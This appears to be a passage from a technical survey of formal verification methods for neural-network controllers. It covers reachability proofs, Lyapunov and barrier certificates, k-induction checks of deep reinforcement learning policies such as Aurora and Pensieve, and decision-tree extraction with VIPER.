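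CLIPPER can split either a range of states or an undecided neuron, and splits whichever should tighten the bounds more. In these tests it never split a neuron. Most of the error came from approximating the plant, so for controllers of this size, a better method for networks alone would have helped little. Splitting the states at later steps as well as at the start made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller for the same number of pieces.

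### Larger systems outside the competition

Verifying loops with more neurons, inputs or state variables often depends on a feature of the system that keeps the proof manageable. FABRIC verified a unicycle controller with 1,000 neurons, twice as many as the competition's, but the plant still has four state variables. Narrow starting ranges help with such wide networks. In the competition's unicycle, the position coordinates start in ranges 0.05 wide and the heading and speed in ranges 0.01 wide, which helps explain why so few of its neurons were undecided. Loops that use camera images have larger networks, but the braking system on which Akinwande and colleagues also tried CLIPPER has only two state variables.

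In 2019, Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig to verify a racing car with a large number of inputs, 21 LiDAR distances. The proof was possible because the plant has only four state variables and the corridor has a simple shape. Once Verisig determines which wall a ray hits, it can calculate the reading from the car's position and heading, so the 21 inputs depend on just three variables.

A platoon, a line of vehicles that follow one another, is one way to reach much higher state dimensions. Each car in the competition's cruise-control problem has three state variables. If 20 controlled cars followed the lead car, the system would have 63 state variables and 20 copies of the network, with 2,000 hidden neurons in total. An interval method such as immrax's would need only two numbers for each state variable, or 126 in all, and could bound each small network separately.

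The totals are misleading because each network sees only its own car and the one ahead. The proof therefore requires little computation, since it consists of 20 linked problems with six state variables each, and no network has more than 100 neurons. Any overestimate of one car's position and speed adds uncertainty for the car behind it. A proof for a long platoon would show that these errors stay under control along the line, but not that the same tool could handle a single vehicle with 63 closely coupled variables.

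### Results by date

All the entries below are finite-horizon proofs. The starting ranges are total widths, in the units of each problem.

| Year | Closed loop and tool | States | Hidden neurons | Horizon | Initial set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Three-variable plant, Sherlock | 3 | 500 | 2 s, 4 steps | Every variable over 0.1 |
| 2019 | Unicycle, Sherlock | 4 | 500 | 10 s, 50 steps | Positions over 0.05, heading and speed over 0.01 |
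| 2019 | Cruise control, Sherlock | 6 | 60, 100, 140 or 200, depending on the version | 5 s, 50 steps | Lead position over 20, following position over 1, speeds over 0.2, accelerations exact |
| 2019 | Racing car with LiDAR, Verisig | 4 | Up to 256 | 7 s | A strip 20 cm wide |
| By 2025 | Quadrotor, CORA and CROWN-Reach | 12 | 192 | 5 s, 50 steps | Six variables over 0.8, six exact |
| By 2025 | Spacecraft docking, JuliaReach | 4 | 512 | 40 s, 40 steps | Positions over 36, velocities over 0.28 (half the full range) |
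| 2026 | Discretised unicycle, CLIPPER | 4 | 500 | 10 s, 50 steps | Same as the 2019 unicycle |

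## Lyapunov and barrier certificates for neural controllers

A certificate function proves that a closed loop stays safe, or settles at a target state, for unlimited time. The function assigns a number to every state, and the proof shows that this number always changes in the required direction as the loop runs. A verifier can check this state by state without following trajectories, so errors do not build up over time as they do with reachable sets. But the check must cover a region that spans every state variable. The largest closed loop verified this way appears to have eight state variables and 32 hidden neurons, compared with 12 and 192 for the competition quadrotor.

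### Two kinds of certificate

A Lyapunov function *V* works like energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every control step. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use the condition

*V*(*x*′) ≤ (1 − κ)*V*(*x*),

where *x*′ is the next state and κ is a constant between 0 and 1. After *t* steps, *V* is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so the state approaches the target.

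The proof covers only a box of states, and the argument fails if a run leaves that box, which can happen even as *V* falls. Yang and colleagues therefore certify the set *S* of states in the box where *V* is below a threshold ρ, and also require that no step from *S* leaves the box. Because *V* falls at each step, the next state is also in *S*, and by induction so are all later states. *S* is a certified part of the region of attraction, the set of all states from which the loop converges to the target.

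Earlier methods required *V* to fall throughout the box and then kept the largest level set that fitted inside it. This makes the proof harder and the certified region smaller. In an example from Yang and colleagues, two state variables each shrink by a tenth at every step and *V* is the sum of their squares. The whole square box is certifiable, but the older method certifies only the inscribed circle, which covers 79 per cent of the box. The loss grows with dimension, since an inscribed ball fills 8 per cent of a cube in six dimensions and 1.6 per cent in eight.

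A barrier function *B* proves safety without proving convergence. It is negative at every unsafe state, and the states where it is zero or positive form the safe set. In continuous time, a run can leave this set only through its boundary. By Nagumo's theorem, which Wang and colleagues use as their starting point, it is enough that *B* does not decrease there, provided its gradient is not zero on the boundary. Verifiers usually check a condition that covers the interior as well. For a plant that moves at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, state it as

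∇*B* · *f*(*x*) + max over *u* of ∇*B* · *g*(*x*)*u* + α(*B*(*x*)) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets *B* fall quickly deep inside the safe set but more and more slowly as it nears zero.

The maximum over *u* means that at least one allowed action must satisfy the inequality, which makes *B* a control barrier function. A safety filter can then correct any controller by choosing the safe action closest to the controller's own. Wang and colleagues note that this gives smoother corrections than switching to a fallback at the boundary. As with Hamilton–Jacobi filters, the proof does not involve the controller's network. To certify one fixed controller, the verifier replaces the maximum with that controller's action and must bound both networks.

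### The worked loop with a certificate

In the one-variable loop used earlier, the controller is *u* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) and each step halves *x*. With *V*(*x*) = *x*², each step cuts *V* to a quarter of its previous value, so the true loop satisfies the Lyapunov condition for any κ up to 0.75.

On [−1, 1], the verifier's linear bounds place *x*′ within 0.25 of 0.5*x*, so |*x*′| is at most 0.5|*x*| + 0.25. This bound is smaller than |*x*| only where |*x*| exceeds 0.5, so the proof is complete for the outer half of the interval, and the verifier has to compute new bounds for the rest.

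On [−0.5, 0.5] the bounds are twice as tight and prove the decrease down to 0.25. Each further round halves the remaining interval, so ten rounds still leave about ±0.001 unproven. Splitting the interval exactly at zero works better, because the controller is linear on either side. But *V*(*x*) and *V*(*x*′) are both zero at the target, so *V* cannot strictly decrease there, and the slightest overestimate makes the check fail.

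A barrier proof avoids this difficulty. Let *B*(*x*) = 1 − *x*², whose safe set is [−1, 1]. The first linear bounds keep *x*′ within ±0.75, so *B*(*x*′) is at least 0.4375. One pass without splitting therefore proves that the loop never leaves [−1, 1].

### The states next to the target

Most Lyapunov proofs treat a small region around the target separately. According to *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025), Yang and colleagues cut out a small rectangle. The 2025 paper instead cuts out a small level set of *V*, for which the proof still guarantees that every run enters the set in finite time and never leaves.

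Linearisation can complete a Lyapunov proof near the target state. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a controller that levitates an iron ball, a system with three state variables. An SMT solver proved the Lyapunov condition outside a small region around the target. Inside that region, the system is almost linear, and the eigenvalues of the linearised closed loop all have negative real parts (the largest is −7.48), so small deviations die out.

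Another option is to let the inequality fail by a small tolerance. A code example in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* sets κ to 0.1 and the tolerance to 10⁻⁶. The proof then shows that *V* settles at or below 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵, so the state converges to a small neighbourhood of the target rather than to the target itself.

A coding error in one study shows how much the excluded region matters. Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023) reported a certificate for a six-variable model of a vertical take-off aircraft. They meant to exclude only states where all six variables were below 0.1 in size, a millionth of the box, but Yang and colleagues found that the code excluded every state where *any* variable was below 0.1, which is 47 per cent of the box. After the correction, training on this problem no longer succeeded.

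### Training against counterexamples

Engineers rarely know a suitable *V* in advance, so they train one, often together with the controller. A learner produces a candidate, and a verifier either proves the condition or returns a state that violates it. The learner then trains on that state and produces a new candidate.

A small linear plant shows how the loop works. Let *x*₁′ = 0.5*x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₂′ = 0.5*x*₂, and let the candidates have the form *V* = *x*₁² + *p* *x*₂².

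- With *p* = 1, the verifier returns the state (0, 1), where *V* rises from 1 to 1.25.
- Raising *p* to 1.5 fixes that state, but *V* now rises from 2.5 to 2.625 at (1, 1).
- With *p* = 2, the change in *V* is −0.75*x*₁² + *x*₁*x*₂ − 0.5*x*₂², which is negative everywhere except at the target, and the loop ends with a proof.

The plant was stable throughout, and the first two candidates failed because they were the wrong functions. A failed check therefore does not show that a controller is unstable.

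Researchers can reduce what the verifier has to prove by building some conditions into the networks. Yang and colleagues subtract the network's value at the target from its output, take the absolute value and add a term that is positive except at the target, where it is zero. Their *V* is therefore zero at the target and positive elsewhere for any weights. A similar subtraction makes the controller hold the plant still at the target. According to *Two-Stage Learning*, two earlier continuous-time methods got this wrong, so the target was not an equilibrium and their convergence claims were unsound.

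Early versions of the loop ran a slow exact solver in every round. Yang and colleagues search for violations by gradient ascent, which is fast on a graphics processor but can miss some, and run the verifier after training. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, point out that fixing individual states does not tighten the verifier's bounds, so they train on the bounds themselves. Their training set consists of boxes that cover the whole region, and after every pass the program splits the boxes it cannot yet verify. On their largest problem the set grew from 44,032 boxes to 20.4 million, and 94 per cent of these needed no further splitting.

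The final verification can start from those boxes. On the largest problem, it took 0.8 hours this way, while a run starting from the undivided region had not finished after 12 hours.

### From exact solvers to bound propagation

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) used an SMT solver. The method works in continuous time, so the solver checks a formula that multiplies the gradient of the Lyapunov function *V* by the plant's rate of change, and the expression for that rate includes the controller. Yang and colleagues report that the method struggled beyond two state variables and that others had trouble reproducing it.

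Dai, Landry and colleagues used mixed-integer programming in 2021. Yang and colleagues credit this approach with better scaling than SMT solving, but it requires a piecewise-linear approximation of the plant. The proof holds for that approximation and extends to the original equations only if the approximation error is also bounded. Wu and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier took 448 seconds on a four-variable cart-pole, while Yang and colleagues checked the same trained model with α,β-CROWN in 129 seconds.

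Bound propagation with branch-and-bound produced the largest results. The table compares the two teams that used it on discrete-time plants. The last column shows Shi and colleagues' certified volume as a fraction of the box's volume. They estimated the certified volume by counting grid points, but the proof covers every state in the certified set.

| Closed loop | States | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Pieces checked by Shi and colleagues | Certified share of the box |
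|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | No model | 2.7 s | 17,940 | 8.4% |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | No model | 16 s | 40.6 million | 0.9% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.1 hours | 49 s | 154 million | 1.0% |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 8.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 2.75 billion | 0.1% |

Shi and colleagues also certified larger sets than Yang and colleagues did, with 16 times the volume for the six-variable quadrotor and 164 times for the lidar version. The lidar problem took them 2.8 hours including training, compared with nine hours for Yang and colleagues.

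Four of the lidar problem's eight variables are the vehicle's height and tilt and their rates of change. The controller cannot measure these directly, so a second network, the observer, estimates them from the lidar distances. The other four variables are the errors in those estimates. The largest physical plant in the table therefore has six variables. The certified set for the lidar problem is also narrow, since the whole box allows only 0.1 metres of height error in either direction.

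The networks are far smaller than those in the reachability competition. Yang and colleagues' quadrotor controllers have two hidden layers of eight neurons, and the lidar version adds an observer of the same size. For both quadrotors, *V* is a quadratic function rather than a network. A neural *V* appears only in smaller problems, namely the two-variable ones, where it has 40 hidden neurons, and a four-variable version of the pendulum in which the controller observes only the angle. The proofs also treat the plant as moving in discrete time steps, of 0.01 seconds for the quadrotors, so they do not cover the motion between steps.

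### Twelve variables, sampled

No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to have raised the limit of eight state variables. *Two-Stage Learning* comes closest by state count, with a 12-variable quadrotor that moves in three dimensions, but it did not prove that result. It reports three levels of evidence: formal verification, a gradient search that finds no violation, and random simulated runs that all converge. Only its two- and four-variable systems fully passed formal verification.

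For the 12-variable quadrotor, more than a million simulated runs converged from the claimed region. By the sampling calculation used earlier for learned value functions, this supports a failure rate below about 0.0014 per cent with 99.9999 per cent confidence. However, longer searches often found states where *V* does not fall, so the Lyapunov condition is false for those functions.

For one of its six-variable systems, the quadrotor in a vertical plane, the verifier proved that runs starting where *V* is at most 0.2 never leave that set. This guarantees safety for unlimited time, but not that the vehicle ever reaches its target. The same study also claims a region of attraction for this quadrotor with a volume of about 6.6 million, based on the gradient search. Shi and colleagues' proved region has a volume of 54. The boxes and plant models differ, but the gap shows how much larger a claimed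 region can be when no proof is required.

*Two-Stage Learning* works in continuous time, which partly explains why its limit for full proofs is lower. It verified the two-variable systems 40 to 10,000 times faster than the SMT solver dReal. On the cart-pole, dReal returned no answer, and the region *Two-Stage Learning* certified is about 330 times as large as the previous best.

A quadrotor model with six state variables has become a standard test. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) uses it with a two-layer controller, eight neurons wide. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a Lyapunov problem for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, in which a small ReLU network replaces the equations of motion. This removes the trigonometric functions, which many verifiers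 cannot handle, but a proof then holds only for the substitute model.

### Bounding the gradient

In continuous time, the verifier has to bound ∇*V* · *f* or ∇*B* · *f*, a sum of products in which both factors vary with the state. Linear bounds fit products poorly. The standard remedy is the McCormick relaxation. If *a* is at least *a*₀ and *b* is at least *b*₀, then (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *b*₀) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

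*ab* ≥ *a*₀*b* + *b*₀*a* − *a*₀*b*₀.

The right-hand side is linear in *a* and *b*. It is less than *ab* by (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *b*₀), so halving the ranges of both factors cuts the largest error to a quarter.

A network's gradient is a product with one factor for each layer. Vertovec and colleagues bound it by applying the relaxation layer by layer, and combine the result with linear bounds on the plant. They divide the state space into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions) and refine the ones that remain undecided. Earlier branch-and-bound methods for barrier functions required ReLU networks, but this one also works with smooth activations. It handled larger barrier networks than SMT-based verifiers could.

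The 2024 method SEEV uses an alternative for ReLU barrier functions, exact enumeration. A ReLU network divides the state space into flat-sided pieces. Within each piece no neuron changes sign, so the network is linear and its gradient is constant. By Nagumo's theorem, only the pieces that meet the boundary *B* = 0 need checking. For example, the function *B*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) has two pieces and a boundary of two points, −1 and 1. The check must also cover the places where pieces meet, because the gradient jumps there. Enumeration does not require approximating the network, but the number of boundary pieces can grow rapidly with the number of neurons and the dimension.

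### Why every state variable counts

In the reachability proofs for the competition quadrotor, six of the 12 variables start at exact values and need no splitting. A Lyapunov proof cannot fix variables like this, because the certified region must extend around the target in every direction. The box for the six-variable quadrotor spans 1.5 metres in each position, at least half a turn in tilt and 8 metres per second in each velocity. Most neurons can probably take either sign over a box this wide until the verifier has split the box many times.

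The 2.75 billion pieces of the eight-variable proof are equivalent to a grid with about 15 divisions per axis. The verifier processed nearly a million pieces per second. At the same resolution and speed, a 12-variable proof would require about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ pieces and take nearly five years. This extrapolation is rough because the verifier splits unevenly and the resolution it needs depends on the plant, but it suggests that faster processors alone will not make proofs with many more variables feasible.

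Tighter bounds reduce the number of pieces the verifier must check. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses the slope and curvature of the function it checks. Suppose the slope is at most 1 and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, and the function must be bounded to within 0.01. If the verifier uses only the function's value at the centre of a piece, the piece can extend 0.01 in each direction. If it also uses the slope at the centre, the error is at most half the square of the distance, so the piece can extend 0.14. In six dimensions, this cuts the number of pieces by a factor of about eight million. The number still grows exponentially with dimension, but much more slowly.

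Shi and colleagues' results show that training that gives a smoother or better-shaped *V* also helps. They describe the restriction to low-dimensional systems as a limitation and suggest splitting on the networks' internal neurons as well as on the state.

### Random disturbances

If random disturbances act on the plant, *V* can rise by chance at any step, so the certificate constrains its expected value. A non-negative function *V* is a supermartingale for the loop if the expected value of *V*(*x*′) is never greater than *V*(*x*). The probability that *V* ever reaches a level *L* is then at most *V*(*x*₀)/*L*, where *x*₀ is the starting state. If *V* is at least 1 at every unsafe state and 0.01 at the start, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 1 per cent. Unlike a statistical guarantee, this bound comes from checking every state, but it assumes that the noise model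 is correct.

In the worked loop, adding zero-mean noise with variance σ² at each step makes the expected value of *V*(*x*′) equal to 0.25*x*² + σ². This is below *x*² only where |*x*| exceeds about 1.15σ. Closer to zero, the noise raises *V* on average by more than the controller lowers it. One can then prove that the loop keeps returning to this neighbourhood of zero, but not that it settles at zero. Other methods aim for a probabilistic region of attraction, the subject of *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025).

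The verifier now has to bound an average over the noise for each piece of the state space, often by dividing the noise range into cells too. A plant with three state variables and three independent noise inputs then needs pieces in six dimensions. Supermartingale certificates have stayed at lower dimension than deterministic ones. Linear bound propagation also applies here, and Vertovec and colleagues cite its use on discrete-time stochastic barrier functions in 2023.

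### Networks of similar subsystems

A compositional certificate combines small functions, one for each subsystem, so no single check has to cover the whole state. Suppose that many copies of the worked loop form a ring and each one also responds to its neighbour:

*x*ᵢ′ = 0.5*x*ᵢ + *c* *x*ᵢ₋₁.

Let *V* be the largest |*x*ᵢ| in the ring. After one step, every |*x*ᵢ| is at most (0.5 + |*c*|)*V*, so *V* decreases whenever |*c*| is below 0.5. The check involves only two variables, and the conclusion holds for any number of copies.

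The coupling has to be weak enough. With *c* = 0.6, if all copies start at the same value, that value grows by 10% at every step. If the copies form an open line instead of a ring, the system still converges at *c* = 0.6, but this certificate cannot prove it because it assumes the worst-case neighbour at every position. As with the platoon of cars, the total dimension is a poor measure of how hard such a proof was.

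### Results by date

The proofs below cover unlimited time. Except where noted in the table, they show that the system converges to the target or to a small set around it.

| Year | Source | Verifier | States | Extent of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Chang and colleagues | SMT solving | 2 | Yang and colleagues report reproducibility problems |
| 2023 | Wu and colleagues | Mixed-integer programming | 4 | Cart-pole, 448 seconds |
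| 2024 | Yang and colleagues | Bound propagation | 6 | Planar quadrotor, 16 controller neurons, 1.1 hours |
| 2024 | Yang and colleagues | Bound propagation | 8 | Quadrotor with lidar, 32 neurons including the observer, 8.9 hours |
| 2024 | Shi and colleagues | Bound propagation with certified training | 8 | Same problem, 164 times the certified volume, 0.8 hours |
| 2025 | *Two-Stage Learning* | Bound propagation, continuous time | 4 | Cart-pole |
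| 2025 | *Two-Stage Learning* | Bound propagation, continuous time | 6 | Planar quadrotor, proof that runs stay in a set, without convergence |
| 2025 | *Two-Stage Learning* | Simulation only | 12 | Three-dimensional quadrotor, no proof |
| 2026 | *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* | SMT solving, with eigenvalues near the target | 3 | Levitated iron ball |

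## Deep reinforcement learning policies in computer systems and games

Lyapunov and barrier proofs need equations of motion, and nobody has equations for how the Internet responds when one computer sends data faster. Researchers who verify policies for computer systems instead use a looser description of the environment that only limits what the policy can observe next. With it, they have proved properties of runs of any length for policies with 25 or 30 inputs and up to 384 hidden neurons. But these proofs cover how the policy responds to certain observations, not what its actions do to the system. In games, most proofs cover either a simpler substitute for the network or one decision at a time.

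### Small networks with readable inputs

In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (2019), Kazak, Barrett and colleagues presented what they believed was the first formal verification framework for deep reinforcement learning. Their tool Verily and its successors, whiRL 1.0 and whiRL 2.0, target policies that manage computer networks and data centres.

Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, who built whiRL 1.0, explain in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (2021) why these policies suit verification. Engineers choose the inputs by hand, so the network doesn't have to extract useful features from raw data and can be small. Of the 13 policies they list, 12 have a fixed size, from 20 to about 1,500 neurons. Each input also has a plain meaning, unlike a single camera pixel, so an engineer can write rules about how the policy should respond to its inputs, for example that it should not slow down when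 no packets are being lost.

Proofs are also useful here because designers often train congestion controllers on emulated networks and then run them on real ones, which can behave differently.

Three policies became the standard test cases:

- Aurora decides how fast a computer should send data. After each change of rate, it records whether delays are rising or falling (the latency gradient), the current delay relative to the lowest one seen (the latency ratio), and the number of packets sent relative to the number arriving (the sending ratio). A positive output raises the rate and a negative one lowers it.
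- Pensieve chooses the resolution of the next few seconds of a streamed video, called a chunk. Its inputs include the download times and throughputs of recent chunks, the seconds of video waiting in the buffer and the sizes available for the next chunk.
- DeepRM assigns waiting jobs to processors and memory. Its input is an image-like grid that shows which resources are in use and what each job in the queue needs.

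| | Aurora | Pensieve | DeepRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 30 | 25 | At least 2,400 |
| History | 10 rate changes | 8 chunks | None |
| Hidden neurons | 48 | 384 | 20 |
| Outputs | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The DeepRM figures are for two resources and a queue of five jobs. DeepRM has the fewest neurons, but its first layer has at least 48,000 weights, compared with 1,537 parameters in all of Aurora.

The verified networks differ slightly from the published ones. Aurora originally used tanh neurons, which the underlying verifier did not support, so Eliyahu and colleagues retrained it with ReLUs and got similar rewards. The published Pensieve and DeepRM networks output a probability for each action, while the verified variants choose an action deterministically.

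### The environment as a transition relation

In whiRL, a state is one complete input to the network, and the transition relation *T*(*x*, *x*′) specifies which states *x*′ can follow *x*. For Aurora, the history in *x*′ must be the history in *x* with the oldest record removed and a new one added. The new record must reflect the rate that the network chose, but the relation does not otherwise constrain the environment's response.

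Where Eliyahu and colleagues cannot describe the environment exactly, they over-approximate it, so *T* allows every move the real system can make and possibly some it cannot. A property proved for *T* therefore also holds for the real system, but a counterexample may depend on a move the real system cannot make.

All three tools make one copy of the network for each of *k* consecutive states and use *T* to link the copies' inputs. Marabou, a verifier for ReLU networks, then searches the combined network for a violation. For Aurora with *k* = 5, this raises the worst case from 2⁴⁸ sign combinations to 2²⁴⁰. The problem is easier than this worst case because the states share history. Five consecutive windows of ten records contain only 14 different records, so the verifier has 42 free inputs instead of 150.

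### Finding violations and proving their absence

Bounded model checking searches for a violation within a fixed number of steps. For a safety property, the verifier looks for a sequence of states *x*₁ to *x*ₖ that begins in an allowed starting state, follows the transition relation *T*, and includes at least one bad state. Any such sequence is a concrete failing run. If there is none, the property is proved only over a finite horizon of *k* states, and state *k* + 1 could still be bad.

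Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens, such as Aurora lowering its rate under heavy packet loss. To find violations, whiRL 1.0 looks for a cycle with no good state, which the system could repeat forever. The search misses violations longer than *k* states and infinite runs that never revisit a state.

A method called *k*-induction can extend a result to unlimited time. For safety, it needs two facts:

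1. No run from a starting state reaches a bad state within the first *k* states.
2. No sequence of *k* consecutive good states, starting anywhere, leads to a bad state.

A system with four states shows the difference between bounded model checking and induction. It starts in A and alternates between A and B. The good state C leads to the bad state D, and no state leads to C. Bounded model checking finds no violation for any *k*, but each search covers only *k* states. With *k* = 1, induction is inconclusive because C leads to D. With *k* = 2, a violation would need a good state that leads to C. None exists, so the system is safe for unlimited time.

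If C could also lead back to itself, this form of induction would fail at every *k* because of sequences like C, C, C, D. The set containing A and B would still work as an invariant, but finding such a set is undecidable in general.

For liveness, the verifier searches for *k* consecutive states, starting from any state, that include no good state. If no such sequence exists, every run reaches a good state at least once in every *k* states. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) added both kinds of induction in whiRL 2.0, which alternates them with bounded model checking and raises *k* until one method succeeds or time runs out.

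### Aurora

The strongest result for Aurora concerns heavy packet loss, meaning that all ten records show delays close to the minimum and at least twice as many packets sent as received. At *k* = 1, whiRL 1.0 found such a state in which Aurora leaves its rate unchanged. For *k* up to 8, it found no cycle in which Aurora never lowers its rate. Those searches took seconds for *k* up to 3 and hours for *k* = 7 and 8, and the searches for *k* = 9 and 10 were unfinished after 24 hours.

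Using *k*-induction with *k* = 5, whiRL 2.0 proved in about 4.5 hours that Aurora cannot go through five consecutive states with heavy packet loss without lowering its sending rate at least once. This rules out cycles of any length in which Aurora never lowers its rate under heavy loss, including those that whiRL 1.0 could not finish checking.

The results for good network conditions conflict. At *k* = 2, whiRL 1.0 found a cycle in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate although no packets are lost and delays are minimal. Amir and colleagues, who say they used the earlier study's formulation, report a proof, also at *k* = 2, that Aurora eventually raises its rate under such conditions. Aurora could repeat the cycle forever without raising its rate, so the two results cannot both hold for the same network and property. The networks may have differed, or the proof may concern a weaker property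 from the earlier study, that Aurora does not keep its rate unchanged forever. For that property, whiRL 1.0 found no counterexample up to *k* = 10. The heavy-loss proof is therefore safer to cite.

Amir and colleagues also used repeated queries to find the limits of Aurora's behaviour. In one search, they fixed the inputs to good conditions and checked whether the output could fall below a given negative value, halving the range of possible values after each query. Within seconds, this bounded how sharply Aurora can cut its sending rate by mistake. In another search, they found how high the sending ratios must be before Aurora always slows down. They call these bounds invariants, but each one describes a single decision. Every Aurora state is an allowed starting state, so any safety property of Aurora reduces to a question about one decision.

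The second search also showed that policies with similar rewards can behave differently. Amir and colleagues trained several copies of Aurora on the same data, and the copies earned similar rewards. In some copies, failures to slow down depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest recent sending ratios, and in others on the absolute values of those two sending ratios.

### Pensieve and DeepRM

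For Pensieve, whiRL 1.0 checked whole short videos, starting after the first chunk. For every *k* from 2 to 8, it found runs in which the policy requested the lowest resolution throughout even though chunks downloaded quickly. When chunks downloaded slowly and the buffer was almost empty, it found no run that stayed above the lowest resolution throughout. The second result is a finite-horizon proof for up to eight decisions by a 384-neuron network, or 3,072 neuron evaluations. The longest query took about an hour.

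Using *k*-induction with *k* = 1, whiRL 2.0 took about 20 minutes to produce a proof that holds for any number of decisions. With this value of *k*, however, the query contains only one copy of the network. The proof considers a single decision, and it applies at every step because it covers every state that meets the conditions.

Those conditions are narrow. The buffer holds exactly four seconds of video, and the eight most recent chunks all took the same time to download, which can be any of 111 values from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1. The proof shows only that the policy never prefers the highest resolution, so it could still choose the second highest.

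Fixing the download times avoids a nonlinear constraint. A chunk's size is its download time multiplied by throughput, and Marabou could not represent a product of two variables. Kazak and colleagues had dealt with the same problem in 2019 by running 160 queries with different fixed download times. Each query took about 40 seconds. They required Pensieve to choose the right resolution in a single decision and found violations under both good and poor conditions. In 55 of the counterexamples for good conditions, Pensieve chose the lowest resolution when it should have chosen the highest.

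Kazak and colleagues proved that DeepRM always schedules a single large job when all resources are free, but they also found that it could try to schedule jobs when no resources were free. Each query took only seconds because most of the inputs were fixed. Some counterexamples depended on input values that exist only to make the grid easier for people to read.

Amir and colleagues then found a broader explanation for such failures. They let the resource inputs take any value, filled the queue with identical jobs, and proved within seconds that DeepRM always gives scheduling the second job a higher probability than waiting. The network therefore never waits in these situations, even when every processor is busy. This proof formally certifies bad behaviour and shows that the earlier counterexamples were typical. It does not entirely match the 2019 results, since Kazak and colleagues found that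 DeepRM could wait with half its resources free and five small jobs in the queue. The two studies may have used differently trained networks.

Kazak and colleagues also checked Custard, an earlier congestion controller by Aurora's designers. They proved in about a minute that Custard has no steady state in which its rate stays unchanged while delays are constant and no packets are lost. Such a state could have left the link underused forever. The proof does not rule out longer cycles.

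More training does not necessarily remove these faults. Eliyahu and colleagues ran whiRL 1.0 after each of Aurora's seven training episodes. The properties that held at the end already held after the first episode, and the others never held. The researchers suggest that the reward heavily penalises a few kinds of failure, which the network quickly learns to avoid, and does little to correct the rest.

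Pensieve appears to be the largest system of this kind with a formal proof. Three policies on Eliyahu and colleagues' list have between 1,024 and about 1,500 neurons, but whiRL 1.0's case studies did not include them. Marzari and colleagues' 2026 survey still lists Marabou as a step-wise verifier and includes no newer tool that extends it across time steps. The largest network with an unlimited-time proof that links several decisions is Aurora's, which has 48 neurons.

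### What a loose environment model leaves out

Aurora's 30 inputs are not directly comparable to the competition quadrotor's 12 state variables. At each step, 27 of the inputs are copies of earlier values. The other three come from the environment, and the verifier needs only their allowed ranges. It does not have to enclose the solutions of differential equations or track a reachable set that grows from step to step.

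The relation does not describe how packet loss depends on the sending rate, so it allows heavy loss to continue however much Aurora slows down. Proofs in this model therefore cannot show that congestion ends or that the link carries a reasonable amount of data. The property proved for heavy loss requires only that the output be negative at least once in five decisions, so a tiny reduction in the sending rate satisfies it.

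The proof also applies only while the observations stay within the stated ranges. If one record has a sending ratio below its range, the proof does not cover the next ten states. But the result holds for any computer network that could produce observations within these ranges, including networks that nobody has modelled.

### Decision trees in place of the network

Games have exact rules, so a proof can cover the outcome. The main obstacle to a proof is then the network, and one solution is to replace it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a deep policy. The tree compares one variable with a threshold at each branch and assigns an action to each leaf.

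As *MAVIPER* (2022) describes the method, VIPER works in rounds. It plays the game with the current tree, records the states that come up, labels each one with the deep policy's action and trains a new tree on all the data so far. States where a mistake is costly appear more often in the training data. The weight of a state *s* is

*V*(*s*) − min over *a* of *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *V*(*s*) is the expected score if the deep policy continues from *s*, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected score if it first takes action *a*. When every action leads to much the same score, the weight is close to zero. This keeps the trees small. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while the same procedure without the weights needed 7,967.

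Bastani and colleagues proved a result about complete games for a toy version of Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. The game has five state variables, which are the ball's position and velocity (two each) and the paddle's position. The extracted tree has 31 nodes. They set out to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so the return takes at most 40 steps. Checking 40 steps is therefore enough to cover unlimited time, because each return puts the ball back in the starting set.

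The SMT solver Z3 first found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. Bastani and colleagues tried two repairs, adding a branch at the top of the tree and lengthening the paddle from eight units to nine. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses.

The proof covers only the repaired tree, so the guarantee is useful only if the tree plays the game. The original network remains unverified. It did not have the failure that was repaired in the tree, but Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it had others.

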